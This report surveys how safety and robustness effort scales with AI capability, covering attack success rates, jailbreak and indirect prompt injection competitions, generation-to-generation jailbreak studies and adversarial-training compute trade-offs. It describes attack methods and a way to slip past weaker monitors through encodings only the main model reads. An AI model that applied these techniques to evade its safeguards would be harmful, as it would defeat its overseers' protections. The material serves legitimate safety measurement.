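# How Robustness and Safety Costs Scale with AI Capability: What the Measurements Show

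## What would have to be measured to know how safety effort grows with capability?

Companies that build large AI models try to keep them from doing harm. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software to detect misuse, pay people to attack their own systems, and sometimes hold back a release. How much of this work a model needs presumably depends on what it can do, but nobody knows how. If the next model is ten times more capable, its developer may need the same amount of safety work, ten times as much, or five hundred times as much. If the same amount is enough, safety is a fixed cost that soon becomes negligible for a growing company. If the need rises five hundredfold, the developer will eventually run short of money, staff or time, and must then slow down or accept more risk.

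### The requirement curve

Three quantities make the question precise. Write C for a model's capability, E for safety effort (what the developer spends on making the model safe, whether in compute, money, staff time or delay), and r for the highest risk that the developer or a regulator will accept. The requirement curve is then

E*(C, r) = the least E for which Risk(C, E) ≤ r.

Plotting E* against C for a fixed r gives a curve, and a stricter r moves the whole curve up. The curve shows what a developer needs to spend, which may be more or less than the actual spending recorded in its budget.

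Most people who argue about how safety effort grows with capability have one of four simple curves in mind. The figures are only illustrations, with effort set to 1 for a model of capability 1.

| Shape | E* | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 | C = 10 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | C² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 400 |
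| Exponential | 2^(C−1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 512 | 524,288 |

A power law is a relation of the form E = k·C^a, in which multiplying C by a given factor always multiplies E by a fixed factor that depends on the exponent a. When C rises tenfold, E rises a hundredfold if a is 2, but only about 3.2-fold if a is 0.5. Taking logarithms gives log E = log k + a·log C, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope a on a plot with two logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies by ten instead of adding ten. The flat and linear rows of the table are power laws too, with exponents 0 and 1. An exponential bends upward on such a plot, but data from a narrow range may not show the bend and could easily suggest the wrong shape. In the table, the exponential is still below the square law at C = 4 and overtakes it only between 6 and 7.

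The closest published model to the requirement curve is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026). In Gan's model, the hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck yet, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S that multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). A model with unprotected hazard h stays within a ceiling c only if h·e^(−S) ≤ c, or equivalently S ≥ ln(h/c). In Gan's numerical scenario, which is based on a forecasting group's judgments rather than estimates from data, the final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer needs about 4.05 units of knowledge, enough to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety research, that takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and twice as long if research is half as productive. Gan points out that nobody has measured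 how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

An older equation, from Aschenbrenner's 2020 work on economic growth and existential risk, gives a different shape. It sets the hazard proportional to total consumption raised to a power ε, times safety production raised to a power −β. If AI capability replaces consumption and the hazard is held at r, the required safety production follows a power law in capability with exponent ε/β. If ε is twice β, ten times the capability requires a hundred times the safety production.

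If danger grows as C^ε in both models, Gan's formula requires a fixed addition to knowledge for every tenfold rise in capability, while Aschenbrenner's requires safety production to be multiplied by a fixed factor. The formulas differ because Gan assumes that each unit of knowledge cuts the remaining hazard by the same proportion (though effort may produce knowledge at a falling rate), whereas Aschenbrenner assumes that each doubling of safety production does. Under Aschenbrenner's assumption, each further unit of safety production reduces the hazard by less. Neither assumption comes from measurement. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's paper, calls his equation "a vast simplification" but says it might turn out roughly right.

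### Stand-ins for capability and effort

Researchers cannot measure capability (C) directly, so they use proxies. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the compute spent on training are easy to count and span many orders of magnitude. But both are inputs, and a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Benchmark scores are closer to what people mean by capability, but a test can no longer rank models once they all answer it perfectly. A model's task time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure has a natural unit and no ceiling, but it depends on which tasks the testers choose.

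The choice of capability scale can change the shape of the curve even when the underlying data are the same. For example, if the required effort grew with the square root of training compute, and each tenfold increase in compute added ten points to a benchmark score, effort would follow a power law in compute with exponent 0.5 but grow exponentially with the score, multiplying by 3.2 with every ten points. Claims that safety needs "grow exponentially with capability" or that a model is "ten times more capable" therefore have no definite meaning unless the scale is specified.

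Safety effort also has to be measured by proxy, using compute, hours, money or delay. Compute suits automated defences such as adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacked examples. Hours suit human work, above all red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Money combines compute and labour in one total, but that total also changes with wages and chip prices. Delay is the number of months a model's release is held back.

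These measures partly convert into one another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety compute therefore means less service for customers or slower capability research, which delays the laboratory. Safety effort can also look flat as a share of compute while growing steeply in absolute terms. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that keeps safety at a constant 5 percent also doubles its safety compute every six months. Either measure is hard for an outsider to establish, because some safety research also advances capability and the two can hardly be told apart from outside the laboratory.

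### Attacks, safeguards and the attack success rate

Risk is the hardest of the three quantities to observe because the events that matter most are rare or have not happened. Most available measurements use resistance to deliberate attack as a proxy. This covers misuse by people but leaves out other dangers, such as a model pursuing goals its developers never intended.

The study of such attacks began with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong even though the right answer has not changed. Researchers first identified them in image classifiers and later in speech recognition and game-playing systems (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*). The equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but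 a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker has to find it only once and can then share it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a plausible set of layered safeguards for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm. A separate classifier screens each request before the model answers, another checks the request and answer together, and either can block and log the exchange. The developer also suspends accounts that keep sending suspicious requests and pays outsiders who report new jailbreaks.

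The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or test items on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. Howe and colleagues count only items that the model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, mistakes that a weak model would make without any attack would be counted as a lack of robustness.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are often not comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, what counts as success and what the attacker may do. For example, if a request has a 1 percent chance of working on any one try, it has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99^392). A single-try ASR and a best-of-392 ASR may therefore differ greatly for the same model with the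 same defences.

Judging whether an attack succeeded adds further error to the measured attack success rate (ASR). If attacks truly succeed at a rate α, and the judge recognises a fraction TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a fraction FPR of the failures as successes, the expected ASR is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which α is 50 percent for two systems and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The reported ASRs are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's answers. The prompts also need checking. In one published set of supposedly forbidden prompts, the same researchers found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without any safety failure.

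### The cost of breaking a system

Even a well-made ASR doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work, which security engineers call the work factor. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the work needed to get round a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a password of four letters, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types a guess at a terminal every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million guesses per second needs less than half a second. The password can be broken in both cases, so knowing only that it can be broken doesn't help the designer. For the same reason, the IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, which adapts a US government glossary, defines the term for an adversary "with specified expertise and resources".

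In cryptography, each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search, so ten more bits offset a thousandfold increase in the attacker's computing power, provided no one finds a shortcut. But Saltzer and Schroeder warned that for many protections the work factor, the effort needed to break them, can't be calculated this way. An attacker can get around them indirectly, for instance by finding a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to predict how long that will take. Most safeguards on language models are of this kind. There are no keys to count, so evaluators have to attack the system and record what it took. They end up measuring the effort required by the easiest attack found so far, which can drop suddenly, with no change to the model, when somebody has a better idea.

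Evaluators can fix the attacker's budget and report the attack success rate (ASR), or fix the ASR and report the effort needed to reach it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), which measures effort in computing operations, argues for the second approach with a hypothetical pair of models. One writes a defamatory article at the first request, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100 percent, so the ASR does not show the tenfold difference in effort.

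Clymer and colleagues sketch a way to estimate risk from the effort needed to evade safeguards. A red team works through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each member spends evading the safeguards. Experts then estimate how many novices per year would attempt the harm, how long each would persist, how the chance of success rises with time spent, and how much damage a success would do. With safeguards, a novice needs t weeks plus the evasion time to reach the same chance of success as after t weeks with an unprotected model, and fewer people persist that long. Summing the expected harm over all attempts and subtracting the harm expected without any AI assistant gives a risk figure to compare with the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it includes all the parts of the calculation and shows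 where capability enters.

If a harmful project would take a novice 40 weeks unaided and an unprotected model cuts this to 30, safeguards that take ten weeks to evade cancel the help. If a later model cuts it to five, the safeguards must take 35 weeks to evade. The necessary work factor has more than tripled, although on this arithmetic it never has to exceed 40 weeks. If the novice could never finish the project alone, the safeguards must instead take longer to evade than the novice is willing to keep trying. The amount a developer must spend to add one week of resistance is a separate quantity, and it may well rise as attackers acquire better tools.

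### Three questions that often run together

Whether more capable models are more robust is a question only about C. To answer it, experimenters run the same attack with the same budget against models of different capability, without adding extra defences to any of them.

Measuring whether defence keeps pace with attack requires comparing the compute each side uses. Howe and colleagues study model size, attack and defence separately before combining them. They plot the compute an attacker needs to reach a fixed attack success rate (ASR) against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. If the slope is 1, the ASR stays the same when both sides double their compute. If it is 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute only doubles what the attacker needs.

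The requirement curve shows how much defence a model needs, and it can't be derived from either of the others. A more capable model might be harder to jailbreak and still need more protection, because each successful jailbreak would do more damage. Defenders might lose ground with every doubling and still be safe enough, if no likely attacker has the budget to succeed. The slope helps with one part of the calculation. If the cost of attack grows as defence spending to the power s, then keeping out an attacker whose budget has grown tenfold takes 10^(1/s) times the defence spending, which is ten times for a slope of 1 and a hundred times for a slope of 0.5. Calculating E*(C, r) also requires knowing how attackers' budgets, and the ASR that society can tolerate, change as models become more capable.

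## Do more capable models resist attack better without extra safety work?

Models that differ only in capability are hard to find, because a developer that trains a larger model usually revises its safety training too and often adds monitoring software before release. Researchers have had to rely on families of models trained by one recipe at several sizes, correlations across many developers' models, and successive releases from the same developer.

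### Early results

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models produce harmful text. They made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The first was a plain language model prompted with a single sample conversation. The second had a longer prompt full of helpful and harmless behaviour. The third generated 16 answers and kept the two that a separate preference model, trained on people's judgments of harm, scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained to maximise the preference model's harmlessness scores through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

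Only the RLHF version became harder to attack as it grew. The plain model, which comes closest to a model without safety work, showed no clear change across a nineteenfold increase in size. The RLHF trend also calls for some caution, because it appears in the preference model's scores, which RLHF maximises, and because the larger models learned from larger preference models. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any version when the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. But those ratings were noisy, with agreement between raters of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

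Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined which safety benchmarks simply measure capability. They combined 12 general tests into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the models' scores differed as much as possible, and correlated it with safety benchmarks across 26 chat models. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the capability score.

Whether more capable models resist attack better depends on the type of attack. On ANLI, a fixed set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, scores had an 81.5 percent correlation with capability. For resistance to three sets of jailbreaks, the correlation was between −28 and −43 percent, so the more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. This difference makes sense because a better reader is more likely to answer a trick question correctly, whereas a jailbreak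 tests whether a model will do something it is able to do.

Part of the negative correlation may come from weak models that look robust only because they aren't competent enough to do the harmful task. *JailMeter* (2026), which ran 11 attack methods against 12 models, reports that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates because they couldn't follow a long jailbreak's instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers.

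A newer audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), compared models within each organisation, which removes some of the differences between developers' training methods. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance averaged +0.26, but it was positive at some organisations and negative at others. After the audit adjusted for capability, the developer's identity still had an effect size of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's developer therefore helps considerably in predicting its jailbreak resistance, even when its capability is known.

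### Evidence from public competitions

The largest body of attack data comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 anonymized models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that each model worked as an agent that could use tools, such as a patient database or an online shop, in 44 simulated jobs with rules. Attackers had to make the agent break a rule, for instance by disclosing another patient's records. They could address it directly or hide instructions in material it would read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Of 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4 percent.

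The organisers then chose 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the average success of such attacks with each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The fit between the two has an R² of 0.097.

A straight-line relation with GPQA scores accounts for 9.7 percent of the variation in robustness, a share known as R². The correlation is the square root of this, 0.31, and it is positive, so more capable models tend to be a little more robust. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its robustness by only about 5 percent.

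This doesn't prove that capability has no effect. R² measures how widely the points scatter around the line, not how steep it is. If the fit rests on 19 models, the true correlation could be anywhere between −0.17 and 0.67, by a standard approximation. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the models from the competition faced some attacks developed specifically against them, while the newcomers did not.

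Comparisons between individual models also show that capability and robustness are only loosely related. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed substantially in how often attacks against them succeeded. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

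A second competition, with newer models, produced almost the same correlation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. This time, attackers usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31 (p = 0.3), and chance alone would produce one at least this strong about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports that the differences between models "did not correlate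 uniformly with model capability".

The pattern was clearer within one model family. Attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. This resembles the 2022 RLHF result. Capability may make a given kind of safety training work better, even if capability does little by itself. But outsiders don't know whether Anthropic put the same safety effort into all three models, and three data points are weak evidence of a trend.

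Results are similar when disruptions are accidental. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much agents' scores fell when their working conditions were disturbed without an attacker. More capable models tended to have smaller drops, but across the ten models tested the association was weak and not statistically significant. On one benchmark, the drops for two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold.

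### Investment and the lagging monitor

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into building and testing them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, describes only a slight trend between models' GPQA scores and their resistance to attack, although some people had expected models to resist harmful requests once they were smart enough to understand what was going on. The expert time needed to break two models released six months apart differed roughly 40-fold, which Davies credits to targeted investment.

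The 40-fold figure can't be attributed to investment or capability alone, because the two models probably differed in both. A comparison within a single model is more convincing because general capability stays the same. The Institute's testers needed far longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, where some companies have concentrated their defences, than for other harmful requests to the same model. Some of that gap may still reflect the subject, since a developer can block a topic more freely when few people have innocent reasons to ask about it.

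Greater capability can also help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker can get past a weaker monitoring model by using a language or encoding that only the main model understands. The developer then has to upgrade the monitor just to keep the same protection. In such a system, the required safety effort rises with the main model's capability, even if that model refuses as readily as its predecessor.

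### Model size and the cost of an attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested whether larger models take more compute to attack. They studied ten models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 from another, with at most ten steps per request. A template attack wraps the request in ready-made text. An iterative attack has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and a gradient-based attack uses the target's parameters to search for text that makes it comply. Three of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which share a safety training method and differ in size. The compute figures below are for the 200-request benchmark and are in trillions of floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

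| Attack | Compute to 50% success, 0.5B parameters | 3B | 7B | Rise from 0.5B to 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% | 73% |
| Iterative | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% | 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% | 94% |

Much of the 20-fold rise in the attacker's compute comes from the target model's size. Running a text of L tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. The 7B model has 14 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, so each query takes about 14 times as much compute. Each step of the gradient-based attack runs 128 candidate texts through the target, and nearly all of the step's compute grows in proportion to the parameter count. If the attack needed the same number of steps at both sizes, its compute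 would still rise almost 14-fold. That leaves a factor of about 20/14 = 1.4, or somewhat more, for any real increase in resistance.

The template attack costs

2 · N(target) · L(answer) + 2 · N(judge) · L(judge)

per step, where the second term is the cost of a separate model that decides whether the answer was harmful. This judge has 8 billion parameters whatever the target, so it adds a fixed cost that dampens the mechanical rise. How much it does so is unclear, because the published figures don't fit together. With the stated judge input of roughly 2,000 tokens, one judgment would take about 32 trillion operations, four times the reported total for the template attack on the smallest model.

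The success rates within ten steps avoid this problem because they don't depend on how much compute each step takes. They show a real gain against the gradient-based attack, whose success rate falls from 99 to 73 percent, but very little against the two attacks that need less compute. An attacker who can choose will use one of those two. Howe and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from size alone in models without safety training.

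Attackers can also avoid the compute needed to develop attacks on a larger model by developing them on a smaller one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks on the 0.5B model and reused them on a model with 8 billion parameters from the next Qwen generation. The attacks worked on 15 percent of requests, and more compute did little to raise that rate. The extra compute a larger model requires also depends on its number of parameters, not its capability. When a developer fits the same capability into a smaller model, each query takes less compute for customers and attackers alike.

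### Robustness lost in later training

Further training can make a model more capable without making it larger, but it can also reduce robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved after successive training stages. All four are the same size, so they use the same amount of compute to process a given text.

Before fine-tuning, the starting model complied with every request within ten steps. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced the template attack's success rate to 50 percent. Training the model to prefer better answers over worse ones then raised it to 67 percent, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90 percent. Over those last two stages, the compute needed for 50 percent success fell from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations. The other two attacks also became more successful again, mostly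 during the preference stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding checkable answers displaces careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

Extra safety training doesn't always make a model more resistant to attack. The iterative attack succeeded on 75 percent of requests to a safety-trained 4B Qwen3 model, compared with 98 percent for the ordinary version. But the gradient-based attack succeeded more often on the safety-trained version, at 67 percent compared with 36. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the gradient-based attack produces unnatural strings of text.

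*aiXamine* (2026) reports an even steeper loss from distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. A smaller model distilled from the reasoning model R1 scored 2.6 on adversarial robustness, compared with 56.9 for another model on the same base architecture. The same evaluation found that above about 4 billion parameters, a model's safety profile depended more on the approach to safety training than on size. A developer that adds capability through later training may therefore need new safety work to keep the model as robust as it was before.

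None of these experiments tested models as large as the leading commercial ones, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used no attacks tailored to a particular defence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that the regularities researchers have found describe how attack success changes with the attacker's effort, not with the size of the model.

### Successive generations from one developer

Models have become harder to jailbreak over several years. *SoK* (2026) tested models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a large gap between the earlier and more recent ones. *JailMeter* finds that attack success falls with newer releases in both the Llama and GPT series. These trends combine capability with whatever safety work each developer added, so they can't show the effect of capability alone. Comparing releases can still show whether a more capable successor is reliably more robust, and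 tests from 2026 suggest that it isn't.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Google's open Gemma models with a program that evolves jailbreaks by trial and selection.

| Generation | Parameters | Attack success, evolved attacks | Attack success, plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7B | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 19.0% | 5.2% |
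| Gemma 3 | 12B | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest generation to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. With only three runs per model, no difference between two generations could reach conventional statistical significance, but every run on Gemma 3 had a higher attack success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or 4. Gemma 3 was also the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the redesign may have disturbed its safety training. Other changes in its data or training would explain the result equally well. Results also varied widely by subject. Success on cybercrime requests fell from 83 percent on Gemma 3 to 2 percent on Gemma 4, but misinformation requests still succeeded 53 percent of the time on Gemma 4.

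Anthropic's recent models have a similarly uneven record. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The success rate was 5.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for its successor Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for the later Fable 5.1.

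The fall in attack success from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 comes from a fair comparison, since both faced the same attacking model. Under the stronger attack, which searches through many variants of a request, much of the difference came from Fable 5 returning no answer to nearly half of the attempts. Among answered attempts, the success rates were almost equal, at 10.1 and 9.7 percent. The rise to Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Franco replaced the attacking model between the two rounds because a stronger one had become available, and this could account for some of the increase. Most of the increase came from a simple attack that rephrases the request persuasively once, without any search. Its success rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent.

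Google's newer Gemini model, by contrast, resisted attack better than its predecessor. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, because some of the attacks came from people who had been targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the best-defended systems, a test may find no difference between generations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Claude and GPT models it tested, so its results can't show which generation is more robust.

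### What a successful attack yields

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which used to limit the damage from a successful attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss of performance for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that more capable models lose less. A jailbroken model typically performed about as well as an ordinary model one or two capability tiers below it, but Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost almost nothing under most jailbreaks on four of the five benchmarks.

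More capable models also have more dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity correlated strongly with general capability, with rank correlations of 81 to 88 percent. If the expected harm from each successful attack doubles and the number of attempts stays the same, the success rate has to halve to keep total expected harm constant. A developer could do without additional safety work only if the slight gain in robustness that seems to come with capability were large enough to offset the increase in harm per attack.

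## Who gains when attackers and defenders both spend more compute?

If greater capability adds only a little robustness, developers have to add the rest deliberately, for instance through adversarial training. Whether that is practical depends partly on how much more compute an attacker needs for each extra unit the defender spends. Howe and colleagues set out to measure this rate in what they describe as the first large public study of how language models' robustness scales.

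### The models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of open models. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so size is almost the only difference between them. The Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are newer and more capable, but less is publicly known about their training.

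Most of the experiments used classifiers, which choose between two labels. The researchers trained models to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. Classifiers let the researchers compare very small models with large ones, since even the smallest Pythia model sorts spam with 98 percent accuracy. They also need no judge, because a label is either right or wrong. And developers use classifiers as content filters, so their robustness matters in its own right.

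All three attacks inserted a short string into the text. One picked the string at random, one found it by gradient-based search, and the third, BEAST, searched for it without using the target's parameters.

Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack's success rate fell from almost 100 percent against the smallest Pythia model to under 20 percent against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word length. The Qwen2.5 chat models became steadily more robust with size on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had already received safety training, which would fit the 2022 result that only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew.

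### The return on attack compute

Attackers got a much more regular return on their compute than defenders got from size. If κ is the attack compute and ρ the attack success rate (ASR), the measurements lie close to the line

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 10^a. If a were 1, ten times the compute would raise a 1 percent ASR to about 9 percent and a 50 percent ASR to about 91 percent. When a is lower, extra compute helps the attacker less.

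Howe and colleagues estimated *a* for each model, then fitted a line to show how *a* changes with model size. They expressed compute as a share of the compute used in the target's original training (pretraining). For Pythia, a given number of attack steps takes the same share at every size, so this measure removes the effect of larger models needing more compute per query. Their appendix gives these results for the gradient-based attack on Pythia models without adversarial training.

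| Task | Change in a per tenfold increase in parameters | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Harmlessness | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Password match | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |

Larger models clearly reduced the attacker's return on two of the six tasks. Across six further fits, which cover BEAST on Pythia and both search attacks on Qwen2.5, the attacker's return (a) fell with model size in three and rose in three, and no R² exceeded 0.47.

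### What adversarial training achieves

In each round of the defence, the researchers attacked a sample of the training examples, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from 8 search steps in the first round to 64 in the last, because a fixed attack would soon have stopped finding weaknesses. They trained the largest models for only 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, to keep the compute roughly similar.

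A small amount of adversarial training made attacks much less successful. On the spam task, a gradient-based attack using 0.0001 percent of pretraining compute succeeded against Pythia models 50 percent of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

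Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more compute on a larger model, and the total compute was higher. Whether safety effort rises or falls with model size in this experiment therefore depends on whether it is measured in examples or in compute.

Developers can't train against every attack in advance, so Howe and colleagues also tested whether the robustness carried over to attacks the models hadn't been trained on. Training against the gradient-based attack protected models of every size against the weaker BEAST attack and against a version of the gradient-based attack with twice as many steps. Training against random strings was less useful, cutting the gradient-based attack's success rate on small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, and larger models gained less.

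Moving the inserted string made the biggest difference. The models had trained on strings at the end of the text. With the string nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though the researchers ran that compute-intensive test only once per model. Larger models therefore generalise better from the attacks they have seen, but in this experiment moving the string could still make their defences unreliable.

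### Reading the offence–defence plot

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the ASR at 2 percent. For each saved version of a model, they ran the attack for more and more steps and recorded the compute per example at which it reached that rate. They then added up the defender's compute, including the cost of finding attacked examples to train on. Plotting attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic axes gives one rising curve for each model size. Where the curve is roughly straight, it follows

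A = c · D^s,

where A is the attack compute needed, D is the defence compute, s is the slope and c sets the height of the line. A k-fold rise in attack compute therefore calls for a k^(1/s)-fold rise in defence compute. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in attack compute calls for a millionfold increase in defence.

The measured slopes are below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains whenever both sides double their compute on the same model. The slopes are even lower when the attack differs from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues don't give numerical values for these slopes. The figures in their appendix describe how the attacker's return changes with model size instead.

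The missing values matter because small differences in slope have large effects. To offset a thousandfold increase in attack compute, a defender needs about 5,600 times the compute if the slope is 0.8, but 1,000 times if it is 1. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the project's earlier results, Gleave (2024) said that doubling the compute for adversarial training would double the compute an attacker needs. That proportional relation corresponds to a slope of 1, so the later paper's result is less favourable to defenders.

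The plot also shows how much more compute the defender uses than the attacker. On the spam task, an earlier version of the paper centres the defence axis on about 0.1 percent of pretraining compute and the attack axis on about 0.00001 percent, which is 10,000 times less. This gap somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because the defender spends compute once to protect every input, while the attacker spends it again for each example. An attacker with 10,000 separate targets would use about as much compute as the defender, unless one attack worked on many of them, as a universal jailbreak does.

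Even when the slope s is below 1, safety can take a constant or shrinking share of a developer's compute, because larger models also take more compute to attack. Suppose that pretraining compute grows p-fold between generations, attack compute grows k-fold, and the curves for different model sizes coincide when both axes show shares of pretraining compute. The required defence compute then grows by a factor of p · (k/p)^(1/s). The table shows this factor for p = 10 and illustrative slopes.

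| Growth in attack compute | Growth in required defence compute, s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Falls to one-tenth |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

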